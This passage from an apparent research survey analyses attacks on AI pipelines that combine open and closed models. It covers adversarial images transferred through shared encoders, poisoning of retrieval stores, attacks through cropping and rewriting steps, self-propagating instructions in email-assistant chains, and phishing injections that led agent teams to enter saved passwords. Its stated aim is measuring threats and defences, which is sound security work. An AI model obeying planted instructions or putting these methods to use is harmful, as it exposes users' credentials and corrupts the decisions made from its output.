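An attacker may be able to download only part of a product's captioner. If a company builds a private language model on top of a public image encoder, the attacker can download the encoder but nothing after it. When the encoder gives two pictures the same vector, the language model receives the same image input for both. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) argues on this basis that access to the encoder is enough for an attack, even on a closed model.

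In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how much a shared encoder helps. They altered pictures to make a model's descriptions contain more *hallucinations*, details that aren't in the picture. They optimised each picture on one of four open models and then tried it on the other three. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA ViT-g/14.

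They report that attacks transferred better between models with the same encoder architecture. Their published figures give the following averages, in percentage points:

| Source and target | Rise in sentences with hallucinations | Rise in hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder (4 pairs) | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Different encoders (8 pairs) | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The largest effect was from LLaVA-1.5 to Shikra, with rises of 10.9 and 12.7 points. Without that pair, the same-encoder averages drop to 5.0 and 6.0, still above the other averages. Each of the four source models had its largest effect on the model with the same encoder by the sentence measure, and three of the four did by the word measure.

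The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Random noise raised the hallucination rates by up to 5 points in some tests. The pattern was also inconsistent when the models answered questions. At the largest pixel limit, pictures optimised on Shikra lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.3 points, while those optimised on the two models with a different encoder lowered it by about 5. Models with the same encoder may also be alike in other ways, such as how they connect it to the language model, so a cleaner experiment would change only the encoder.

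Wang and colleagues also tested their images on GPT-4o mini, where hallucinated words increased by 3.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where they increased by 5.3%. Outsiders don't know which encoders these models use, so they can't tell from these results whether a shared encoder made a difference. Fu and colleagues showed that fingerprinting can sometimes identify the encoder in a product. An attacker who identifies it no longer has to rely on such modest transfer effects.

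### Hardening the encoder

Developers can use *adversarial training* to make the open component harder to attack. They alter pictures to make it fail, then adjust its parameters so that it gives the right output anyway. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) proposed a version of CLIP trained this way that can replace the original without other changes to the model. They reported much better resistance to attacks and little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

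Such replacements did less well in a stronger test. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put several hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model using its own gradients. Their strongest attack uses several correct answers for each picture and retries the pictures that resist the first round. The captions below are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100. The questions are about text in pictures, which makes them the published test most relevant to reading invoices.

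| Encoder | Caption score, ordinary pictures | Caption score, strongest attack | Questions about text, ordinary pictures | Questions about text, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP (hardened replacement) | 85.6 | 11.2 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| FARE (hardened replacement) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (hardened during large-scale training) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0% | 16.4% |

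FARE and Sim-CLIP, an earlier encoder by Hossain and Imteaj, keep their vectors close to those of the original CLIP so that developers can swap in either encoder without retraining the language model. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits how robust the encoders can become. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have this restriction. It was trained adversarially from the start on a very large set of pictures and captions, and the researchers then retrained LLaVA to work with it. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L kept about 43% of its caption score, while FARE kept 15%.

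Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA raised the caption score under attack further, from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on a wider set of questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered scores on ordinary pictures by a few points. When the encoder was the original CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on ordinary pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced performance to about zero. The language model evidently can't learn to correct for an encoder that is so easy to attack.

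In the table, any wrong output counts as a success for the attacker, but the invoice supplier needs a particular wrong total. Targeted attacks on LLaVA succeeded almost every time with the original CLIP, and mostly succeeded with FARE at the larger pixel limit. AdvXLCLIP-L stopped most of them. The test used only 25 pictures, with three target captions each, and limited pixel changes to 8/255, about half the limit in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't show how well a hardened encoder would resist the captioner attack at its original strength.

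Malik and colleagues tested a less demanding defence, which adds random noise to each picture just before the encoder processes it. This brought the original CLIP's performance under attack close to that of the hardened models. An altered picture seems to depend on a precise pattern that noise disrupts. As the noise increased, the similarity between the vectors of altered and original pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still helped when the attacker optimised over many noisy copies of the picture, but they say it doesn't withstand an attacker who knows the whole system and adapts fully to it. They also found that warnings in the prompt helped very little, as in the results on web agents.

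A mixed system gives developers more freedom to use the better encoders. The open captioner passes only text to the closed model, so a developer can replace the captioner's encoder and retrain the captioner without changing the closed model. If the public encoder is part of the closed model, only the model's owner can replace it.

How much a hardened captioner would reduce the final success rate depends on whether the closed model also receives the image. In Wu and colleagues' agents it does, so an attacker who can no longer control the captions could return to the transfer attack. That attack succeeded 10% of the time without captions and would probably do better with current methods. In the simple invoice assistant, the language model receives only the reader's output, so the supplier would have to get the false total past the hardened reader.

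## What changes when an open model chooses the documents a closed one reads?

An open captioner or text reader rewrites what the attacker supplies before the closed model receives it. An open embedding model leaves the text alone and only decides whether the closed model receives it at all. If E(q) is its vector for the question q and E(d) its vector for a stored passage d, the language model receives the few passages (often three or five) with the highest similarity

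$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(d)\big)$$

Suppose the company in the invoice example keeps contracts, price lists and supplier letters in such a store, and an employee asks what payment terms apply to a supplier.

Researchers call the planting of false passages in such a store *corpus poisoning*. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the attack into two conditions. The search has to return the planted text, and the language model has to give the attacker's answer once it has that text. As with the text reader, the chance of success is the product of the two:

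$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer follows the text} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The formula assumes only that the model wouldn't give the attacker's answer without the planted passage, which is reasonable for a specific false claim. It doesn't require the two factors to be independent. An attacker with the embedding model's weights can raise the first factor, because they can compute how close a passage is to a question before planting it. The weights don't help with the second factor. For that, the attacker has to write a persuasive passage, perhaps testing it on a replica.

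Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured both factors in a real mixed system. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, with its default open embedding model, MiniLM, and the API-only GPT-4o-mini. They then planted ten passages, each made of a sentence disparaging Harry and a string of words optimised on MiniLM. The victim's 20 questions were about how the books portray him. The search returned a planted passage for 65% of them, and 35% of the answers turned negative, so

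$$P(\text{answer follows} \mid \text{retrieved}) = \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.54$$

When Ben-Tov and Sharif planted the sentence without the optimised strings, the search returned it for only 5% of the questions and no answer turned negative. Using the weights therefore raised the first factor, the retrieval rate, from 0.05 to 0.65. The figures are rough, since 0.54 represents only 7 answers out of 13. But the attack had no special advantages, because they had built the passages for an earlier experiment, using other people's web searches about Harry Potter, and reused them unchanged.

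### Moving a passage towards the questions

The attacker rarely knows the exact question, so they collect n sample questions on the topic and look for a string t to add to their message m:

$$\max_t \; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i)\Big) \cdot E(m \oplus t)$$

The symbol ⊕ means the two texts are joined. The attack looks for the string that brings the passage's vector closest to the average vector of the sample questions. It uses the gradient to choose candidate word swaps and keeps the one with the highest exact similarity.

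*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of the attack on 2.6 million Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions and 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO, two public collections that come with real search questions. The researchers optimised between 1 and 500 passages on sample questions, then tested them on questions the attacker hadn't seen. They counted how often a planted passage reached the top 20 results, but didn't have a model answer the questions. On Natural Questions, a single passage succeeded for 84% of questions with the open model Contriever, but for at most 1% with the four other single-vector models. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded for at least half of the questions on all five models.

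Most of those passages contained no message. When each one had to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, a single passage reached Contriever's top 20 results for only 12% of questions. Using ten passages raised this to 60%.

Attack results on Contriever are a poor guide to how vulnerable other models are. Contriever measures similarity with the dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by both their lengths. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score well against many questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine open embedding models and found that those using the dot product were generally easier to attack. With ten passages among 8.8 million, their attack placed a passage in the top ten results for 100% of unseen questions on a chosen topic with Contriever, 70% with E5 and 38% with MiniLM.

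### When copying the question is enough

An attacker who does know the question can use a much simpler method and put the question itself at the start of the planted text. Zou and colleagues compared this with starting the text with a string optimised on Contriever's weights. They chose 100 questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4 write five short texts per question, each supporting a false answer. They then tested each text with either the question or the optimised string in front. The search returned five passages. The last two columns average the results for three API-only models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

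| Collection | Stored texts | Planted share of returned passages, question copied | Planted share, optimised | Attack success, question copied | Attack success, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Across all nine combinations of collection and model, success averaged 94.2% when attackers copied the question and 95.7% when they used the weights for optimisation. White-box access added about 1.4 points. Both rates are slightly too high because any answer that contained the false one counted as a success. A manual check of GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions lowered success from 97% to 92% with copying and from 99% to 93% with optimisation. Some planted texts had placed the false claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated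 that qualification.

Their other tests show that both conditions are necessary. On Natural Questions, planted texts containing only the question filled all five places, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false information filled 48% of the places, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

Optimising may slightly reduce the second factor. When one of the five returned passages was planted, PaLM 2 gave the false answer 49% of the time if that passage began with the question and 42% if it began with an optimised string (averages over the three collections). Zou and colleagues suspect that repeating the question helps persuade the model, and that optimisation sometimes damages the meaning of the text. If the 7-point difference is real, an attacker with one planted text would do better to copy the question whenever the copied version is retrieved more than about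 86% of the time (0.42/0.49), even if the optimised version were always retrieved.

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, copying did much worse. With one planted passage and a known question, it reached the top ten 56% of the time on average across the nine models, while optimising always put the passage first. The studies differed even on the same 8.8 million texts and the same embedding model, ANCE. Planted texts with the copied question took 91% of the top five places in Zou and colleagues' test, but reached the top ten only 31% of the time in Ben-Tov and Sharif's, so the choice of embedding model isn't the only cause. The more likely reason is the message, because Zou and colleagues' texts discussed the subject of the question, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's were unrelated toxic statements. Copying therefore works well for planting a false answer to a question, but less well for planting unrelated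 material, such as an instruction to the language model.

Access to the weights also matters more when the attacker knows less about the question. The table shows how often a planted passage ranked in the top ten among MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.

| What the attacker has | Planted passages | MiniLM, questions copied | MiniLM, optimised | Nine models, questions copied | Nine models, optimised |
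|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 33% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Sample questions on the topic | 1 | 0% | 12% | 2% | 42% |
| Sample questions on everything | 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 22% |

The two Contriever models account for most of the 22%, and the median model is at about 10%.

Optimising also helps more when many passages compete for the top places. In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand among 8.8 million passages, over 100,000 of which mentioned the iPhone or Apple. Ten plain advertisements never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone. After optimisation on E5, they reached it for 76% of unseen questions. The test did not include an answering model.

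The supplier in the invoice example is probably somewhere between these cases. They can guess that someone will ask about their payment terms, but not how the question will be worded. Zou and colleagues tested this by rewording each question before the search. The share of returned passages that were planted fell to 83% with copying and 94% with optimisation on Natural Questions, and to 70% and 80% on MS MARCO. Optimising with the weights now added 10 or 11 points to retrieval, about twice as much as before. Yet average success with PaLM 2 was almost the same for both methods, at 86% with copying and 87% with optimisation, because there were five planted texts and the attack could still succeed if one or two were not retrieved.

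### Attacks built on a different embedding model

If the product uses an API-only embedding model, or the attacker has identified the wrong open one, an optimised passage has to work on a model it wasn't built for. Zhong and colleagues found that passages built for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar model, such as Contriever's fine-tuned version, and never on a model from another family. Optimising on the wrong surrogate can do worse than not optimising at all. *RIPRAG* (2025) reports that, against a more complex retrieval system with the open model GLM4-9B writing the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker optimised on a simpler surrogate and 29% when they just copied the question.

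Several later studies report much better transfer. *Joint-GCG* (2025) optimises a planted text for the embedding model and the answering model together, and reports strong transfer in both directions between Contriever and BGE, two open embedding models. Transfer between answering models was weaker. Texts built for Llama 3 produced the attacker's answer on Qwen2 41% of the time, and texts built for Qwen2 had the same success rate on Llama 3. *Confundo* (2026) trains a text generator against three embedding models at once, which also helped against models outside the group, whereas training on a single model mainly helped against that model.

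The most detailed recent test is *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), which plants one text per known question in a 361,000-passage subset of Natural Questions and in the full 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. When the attacker had the weights of the target's embedding model, Contriever, the planted text reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions on Natural Questions and 81.3% on MS MARCO. The average was 64.7% on embedding models not used to optimise the text, including commercial ones. Success ranged from 48.6% to 57.5% across the four answering models, which were three small open ones and the API-only GPT-3.5-Turbo.

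Qian's 64.7% is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' near-zero figures because the planted texts are very different. Zhong and colleagues' passages were mostly nonsense that suited one model. Qian starts from the passage the search already ranks first for the question, rewrites it a little and adds a sentence with the false claim. Any good embedding model should rank such a text highly. Qian says the optimisation is meant only to keep the ranking from collapsing once the false sentence is added, not to beat the original passage. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the starting text. The attacker also has to know what the store contains, which is easy for a copy of Wikipedia but hard for a company archive.

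Qian also repeated older attacks under the same stricter rules, with one planted text per question and GPT-4 judging whether the answer endorsed the false claim. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from the published 97% to 48.2%, and Joint-GCG's from nearly 100% to 62.8%. Joint-GCG still beat Qian's own attack, which reached 57.5% with the same open answering model, but Joint-GCG's texts read so unnaturally that a simple filter would catch most of them.

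The second factor is harder to estimate for current products, because the API-only answering models in these studies, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may resist planted text better, as GPT-4o resisted false captions better than GPT-4V did. But training a model to ignore untrusted instructions may not help here, because an attacker can plant a false claim in the style of an ordinary document, without including any instructions.

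### Getting a text into the store

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can add text to the store. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate comes from research on poisoning training data, where an edit only has to last until someone copies the site. A search index that updates often would also pick up any later correction of the edit.

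Whether an edit survives depends partly on how natural it sounds. In a small study of 150 passages, reviewers judged 78% of Qian's texts likely to survive review, compared with 12% of texts made with Zhong and colleagues' method. Qian calls this preliminary evidence about how plausible the texts seem, not about whether real editors would let them stand. Planted texts are also hard to find by accident, since in Zou and colleagues' tests they turned up for fewer than 1% of the questions they weren't aimed at.

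Strangers can't add documents to a company's archive, but the invoice supplier may already be able to do so legitimately, if the company files their price lists and letters there. For questions about that supplier, their letter may be the only relevant document, in which case the search will return it without any optimisation. An open embedding model helps the supplier more if they want the letter to come up for questions about something else, such as the company's approval rules, where it has to compete with documents they can't read.

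Public collections may also contain texts from several attackers with opposing aims. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites benchmarks suggesting that success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading in such cases.

### What the defences achieve

The measurements below come from different attacks and count different things, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Defence | What the study measured | Without the defence | With the defence |
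|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search instead of vectors | Optimised passages in the top 20 (Zhong and colleagues) | 99% | 0% |
| Rejecting unusually long vectors | Optimised passages in the top ten, attacker adapts (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Returning 50 passages instead of 5 | False answers, question copied, HotpotQA (Zou and colleagues) | 99% | 41% |
| Rewording the question | False answers, question copied, three collections (Zou and colleagues) | 96% | 86% |
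| Search and answer defences combined | False answers, one planted text (Qian) | 57.5% | 25.6% |

The first row covers only one kind of attack. Keyword search ranks texts by the words they share with the question, so it ignores nonsense built for an embedding model, but a text that contains the whole question should rank very high. *Confundo*'s texts, which read more naturally, also worked against keyword search and against a *hybrid* engine, which combines keywords with vectors. Adding keyword search therefore reduces the advantage of having the embedding model's weights, but does little against an attacker who doesn't need them.

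Software can easily detect passages that copy the question. The attack in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) avoids this check by training a text generator that is penalized for reusing the question's wording and rewarded for closeness to the question in the target model's vector space. If products begin to filter copied questions, access to the weights would help attackers by more than the 1.4 points Zou and colleagues reported.

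Filters for unnatural text have had mixed results. They usually measure *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Such a filter caught Ben-Tov and Sharif's original passages, but versions optimised to read more fluently kept most of their success on E5. Zou and colleagues' texts already had nearly normal perplexity, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject many legitimate documents.

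Reranking made little difference when Garra and colleagues tried it in Open WebUI. Qian tested it together with hybrid search and *passage isolation*, in which the language model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. The best combination cut the attack's success rate to 21.3%. The combination in the table made the system about six times slower. A reranker can also be an open model, and when the attacker optimised against the one in use, the rate at which the planted text reached the top ten recovered by 6.2 percentage points.

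Limiting how many passages can come from one source is easy, and Zou and colleagues' data suggest how much it would help, although they didn't test it directly. When the question was copied into the planted passages, PaLM 2 gave the false answer 44% to 54% of the time if one of the five passages was planted, and 99% to 100% of the time if all five were. A limit of one passage per source would therefore roughly halve the success rate of an attacker who controls a single source, but someone with several accounts or websites could get around it.

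*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further and claims that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber texts with the correct answer. The 44% to 54% result doesn't refute this, because the other four passages may not have contained the correct answer. If the claim is right, a source limit protects well when several genuine documents answer the question, but hardly at all when only the supplier's letter does.

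## What if the attacker has a copy of only the last model?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had a copy of the model that reads or selects the material, and a closed model acted on the result. The order can also be reversed. Suppose the company in the invoice example uses an API-only service to crop the total from each scan, then runs an open text reader on the crop. The supplier can download the reader and compute which pixel changes would make it read 1,900 as 9,100. But the reader receives only the closed service's crop, and that service may crop the scan differently once the pixels have changed.

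Collado and Stangl presented an attack for this situation, Keep on Swimming, at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Their attacker can query the first model, h1, and see its outputs, but lacks the resources to build a surrogate for it. The attacker has a surrogate for the last model, h2, and can compute gradients.

### Attack, paste back, check

The attack first passes the original image through h1 to get the crop. It then takes K gradient steps, changing the crop to move h2's output towards the attacker's target text. Finally, it pastes the altered crop back into the full image in its original position and passes the result through h1 again.

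If h1 cuts out the same rectangle and h2 reads the target, the attack is finished. If the rectangle is the same but h2 doesn't yet read the target, the attack runs for another K steps. If h1 now cuts out a different rectangle, the attack restarts from the new crop, keeping the earlier changes to the image. If it hasn't succeeded after a set number of restarts, the attack stops.

The attack queries h1 roughly once every K gradient steps, so a large K saves queries but can waste many steps on a rectangle that h1 no longer uses.

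The older solution is *expectation over transformation*, which means averaging over the changes that the first step might make. In Collado and Stangl's version, each step cuts ten random rectangles around the amount and looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} S\big(c_i(x+\delta)\big)$$

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the random cuts and S measures how close h2 is to reading the target. In words: find one perturbation that works well on average, wherever the cut falls. This method doesn't consult h1 while it builds the attack, but the attacker has to guess how h1's cuts vary.

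### The cheque test

The test used the cheque reader described earlier. Its h1 was CRAFT, a model that finds text in images, and its h2 was Microsoft's text recogniser. Each of the 20 attempts aimed to change the amount read from the cheque to a specific different amount, such as from 79.12 to 100.00. All three attacks used the same existing method for the gradient steps, which needs the weights of the recogniser's image encoder but not of the part that writes the text.

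The table gives averages over all attempts, including failures. An *edit* is one character inserted, deleted or replaced, so a reading with zero edits matches the target exactly.

| Attack | Success | Edits from target, crop alone | Edits from target, whole cheque | Image error | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the crop once and paste it back | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 50 |
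| Average over ten random crops | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 375 |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 85 |

In the first row, the simple attack left the reader's output less than one character from the target when tested on the crop alone. When the whole cheque went through CRAFT, the average distance was 4.8 edits, about the same as the distance between 79.12 and 100.00 before the attack.

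Twenty attempts are few, so the true success rates could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed rate p̂ reasonably well:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here n is 20 and z is 1.96. The interval is 58% to 92% for Keep on Swimming's 16 successes and 11% to 47% for the averaging attack's five. The intervals don't overlap, so Keep on Swimming is very probably better on cheques like these, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than 55 points.

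The edit distances also show how the attacks fail. A success has zero edits, so all the edits come from failures. Keep on Swimming averaged 1.1 edits over 20 attempts, or 22 in total, which is 5.5 for each of its four failures. By the same calculation, the averaging attack had 3.0 edits per failure. When Keep on Swimming failed, it seems to have failed completely, while the averaging attack often got part of the number right. Keep on Swimming's failures came almost entirely from the cropping, because on the crops alone its results were off by a total of one edit across all 20 attempts.

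Collado and Stangl's summary says that the loop's perturbations are 9.4% smaller, based on the drop in image error from 0.53 to 0.48, but they are 23% larger than the simple attack's. The loop also took much less computing time than averaging, at about 106 seconds per successful cheque compared with 1,500 (time per attempt divided by success rate).

Before designing the loop, the researchers attacked the whole system with HopSkipJump, the label-only method that Sitawarin and colleagues also used. The attack reached its target, with the system reading 25.86 as 100.00 in the published example, but the noise was so obvious that the researchers counted the attempt as a failure. They report no success rate or query count for this attack, so it can only be compared with the loop qualitatively. A version that changed only the pixels inside the crop might do better, since Sitawarin and colleagues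 found that HopSkipJump wastes much of its perturbation when it ignores the processing step.

### What the attacker has to see

Collado and Stangl say they are confident that the attack will extend to "a mix of open/closed source foundation models". Their test supports part of that claim. The surrogate for h2 was the target model itself, which would be a serious weakness if h2 were closed. Using a related model instead of the target's own weights cut success by more than two-thirds in one of the code-screening tests by Sun and colleagues. If attacks on cheques lost the same proportion, which no one has tested, the loop's 80% success rate would fall to about 23%. But if the last model in a mixed system is open and unmodified, the attacker does have the target model, and the test represents that case fairly well.

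Assuming access to h1 is harder to justify. To run the loop, the supplier has to know whether the rectangle moved and what the new crop looks like. A finished product usually returns neither, and the clerk would see only the final amount. However, if the closed first step is a commercial service, the supplier can open an account, send it altered scans and get the crops back. They can then run the entire loop in private and submit one finished invoice.

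If the first step is the company's own unpublished code, the supplier can't run the loop and has to average over guessed crops instead. The 25% figure is more relevant to that attacker. It's probably too high, because the researchers knew roughly what the segmenter would cut out and tuned the method for the best results.

The researchers also made the test easier by using only cheques whose amounts CRAFT had found correctly. They don't report how many queries the loop made to h1. They expect it to need far fewer than training a surrogate for h1 would, but leave it to later work to measure this and to establish when the loop converges.

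### When a change can be put back

The loop depends on pasting. Let u be the altered material that the attacker wants h2 to receive, and let R(x, u) be the original input x with u put back in its place. The attack works if

$$h_1\big(R(x, u)\big) = u$$

The condition is that the first model returns the altered material unchanged when it processes the repaired input. Cropping meets this condition whenever the rectangle stays where it was, because a crop copies pixels without altering them. The attacker also knows exactly where each pixel belongs in the full image. The only possible failure is that the rectangle moves, and the loop checks for that.

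In their formal description, Collado and Stangl set a weaker condition, that h1's output be the same kind of thing as its input. They give two language models in a row as another example, since both take and produce text. But matching formats aren't enough. A program that replaced every document with the word "received" would also turn text into text, but no change to the document would affect its output.

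Their more specific example is a closed model that extracts quotations relevant to a question, followed by an open model that answers from those quotations. The attacker can edit the quoted sentence inside the document. The edit may make the first model choose a different sentence, just as pasting a crop may move the rectangle, and the attacker can then restart from the new quotation. Document search has the same structure, since the software selects passages without rewriting them.

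Unlike a crop, a language model that quotes text can miscopy it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, asked two OpenAI models to quote harmless emails word for word and checked whether each reply contained the complete source, ignoring spacing and capital letters. It did in 47 of 48 replies from GPT-6.1 Sol, but in only 22 from the smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. The emails used ordinary sentences, and a string of odd characters optimised for h2 might well be copied less accurately.

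The condition fails altogether when the first model summarises or paraphrases. The first model writes new text, so the attacker cannot get u to h2 by pasting it into the original. They would need a document whose summary is u, and often none exists, because a summariser is very unlikely to write the kind of string that an optimiser finds for h2. The attacker can still send many candidate documents through the first model and keep those that work, or write a message that the first model is likely to pass on in its own words.

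### Searching through a rewriting step

*Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) used an earlier, simpler form of the search approach, in which the rewriting step was to machine-translate each text from English into another language and back. The attacks changed a few words in a film review so that a classifier misjudged whether the review was positive. The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same reviews.

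On average over six published attacks, more than 66% of the altered reviews stopped working after translation through at least one of Spanish, German and French. Fewer stopped working when only one language was considered. Even with TextFooler, the least robust of the six attacks, about 51% of the altered reviews survived translation through any given language.

Bhandari and Chen then add translation to the search itself. After each word change, their program translates the review, runs the classifier on the result and discards the change if the attack no longer works. Every altered review it keeps survives the translations used in the search. This search finds between 60% and 75% as many altered reviews as the original attacks.

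If the attacker knows which translation the system uses, this is a clear gain. On film reviews, TextFooler goes from about 51 surviving reviews per 100 to about 71. If the system uses a different language from those in the search, the gain may disappear. Altered reviews built on two languages survived the third 71% of the time on average, up from 51%. But if the search again found only 71% as many of them, then

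$$0.71 \times 0.71 \approx 0.50$$

which is no better than ignoring translation. Bhandari and Chen don't report both numbers for the same test, so this is only a rough estimate. It does suggest that the attacker needs access to the actual rewriting model, and not just some similar one.

If the first model is closed, testing each candidate replacement takes one call to it. The search tried up to 40 replacements per word, so trying to replace 20 words could take 800 calls, which would cost about 20 cents at the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier. That cost is trivial, but an attacker can run the search only if they can query the first model.

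### Messages that other models pass on

A message in ordinary language can still work after being reworded. Xiao tested this with a chain of three email assistants running on the same model. An old email in the first assistant's records contained a harmless instruction to add seven to the ticket number in each new message, report the result and pass the instruction on. Each later assistant received the previous one's reply and a new ticket number, so copying an old answer wouldn't work.

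Xiao tested 72 versions of the instruction, which differed in framing and form. A version counted as successful if the second and third assistants both did the new sum. Nineteen versions succeeded with GPT-6 Luna and none with GPT-6.1 Sol, where no assistant in any chain did the sum even once. Luna had written most of the versions, which may have made them more likely to work on Luna, and Sol was allowed some reasoning while Luna was not. The test also gave each reply directly to the next assistant, without a search step that might have missed it.

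The attack could succeed without the first assistant closely copying the old emails. In one successful chain, a detector that compares the reply's wording with that of the emails scored the reply 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet both later assistants followed the instruction.

Chance plays a large part in whether a given version works. In an earlier run with the same 72 versions, 13 had succeeded with Luna. Across both runs, 25 different versions succeeded at least once, so only seven succeeded twice:

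$$13 + 19 - 25 = 7$$

Versions that worked in the earlier run worked again 54% of the time (7 of 13), compared with 20% for those that had failed (12 of 59). A message that succeeds in a single trial on a replica is therefore more likely to work on the real system, but its odds there are still close to even.

Longer chains damage instructions more. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated personal assistants read documents, store notes in private memory and later write new documents for other people's assistants. An instruction that had to pass through the assistants' own notes and writing degraded at every handover, because the assistants summarised it, paraphrased it or left parts out. In *AgentWorm* (2026), instructions that each model rewrote also gradually became vaguer and lost their claim to authority. For example, a "Coordinator directive" became a "Peer suggestion". Material that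 the agents passed along unchanged, as a link or a file, travelled more than four steps on average in tests that allowed five.

What a model leaves out depends partly on its instructions. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies chains without an attacker, in which each stage sees only the previous stage's output, and reports accuracy losses of up to 40 percentage points. In one comparison, some first stages were told to pass on only the quantities in a problem and the question, while others were also told to pass on every stated relationship between the quantities, which a later stage may need.

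The same filtering would affect an attack on the invoice assistant. Suppose a closed model reduces each supplier letter to a payee, an amount and a due date, and an open model then recommends whether to pay. The summary would probably omit an instruction to skip the assistant's checks, but it would keep a false amount because the closed model has to report the amount. A false fact in an expected place should therefore survive rewriting more easily than an instruction.

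This limits what the supplier gains from the last model's weights. Gradients are most useful for finding exact strings, which a rewriting step usually destroys. The supplier could still generate many likely summaries, run the open model on all of them and choose a false claim that works on most. This would be the text version of averaging over random crops. Neither Collado and Stangl nor the later studies above tested this attack on a chain with a closed first model and an open last one.

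### Teams of agents

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) may look like better evidence on this point. It compared a single web agent with a team in which specialists handled shopping, files, stored passwords and so on. Both designs had the same tasks, model, tools and browser. In one attack, an email led the agent to a page that imitated Amazon's sign-in form at a different address, and the attack succeeded if the agent entered the user's saved password.

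| Model | Success against single agent | Success against team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |

Each percentage covers 36 runs, made up of 12 with ordinary prompts, 12 with added security warnings and 12 with an extra planning step. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5.4 gave away the password in none of the 12 single-agent runs and 11 of the 12 team runs. The attack nearly always worked on the other three models, with either a single agent or a team.

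Malla and Siby think the team loses the suspicious context as agents restate the task for one another. A request to follow a link in an email becomes a request to check a product, and then a request for Amazon login details. The agent that holds the passwords receives only the last request. If they are right, this rewriting can help an attacker by removing warning signs, although it can also hinder the attacker by removing instructions.

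A second attack, which tried to get the agent to upload the user's login data, had less consistent results. It succeeded more often against teams than against single agents with both Claude models (58% compared with 6% for Sonnet 4.6) and slightly more often with GPT-5.4, but less often with GPT-5.2 (47% compared with 75%). Of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that the researchers examined, 22 failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, not because the team was more careful.

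The rise from 11% to 69% comes from how the work is divided. Mixing open and closed models can't explain it, because every agent in both designs ran on GPT-5.4, which is API-only. Malla and Siby tested no open models, and their attacker controlled only web pages and used no model's weights.

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, did test open models in teams, using 300 attack cases and ten models. When the attack text arrived through a tool or an outside source, it succeeded less often against closed models:

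| Team layout | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent plans and assigns the work | 15.6% | 39.2% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 37.6% | 75.2% |
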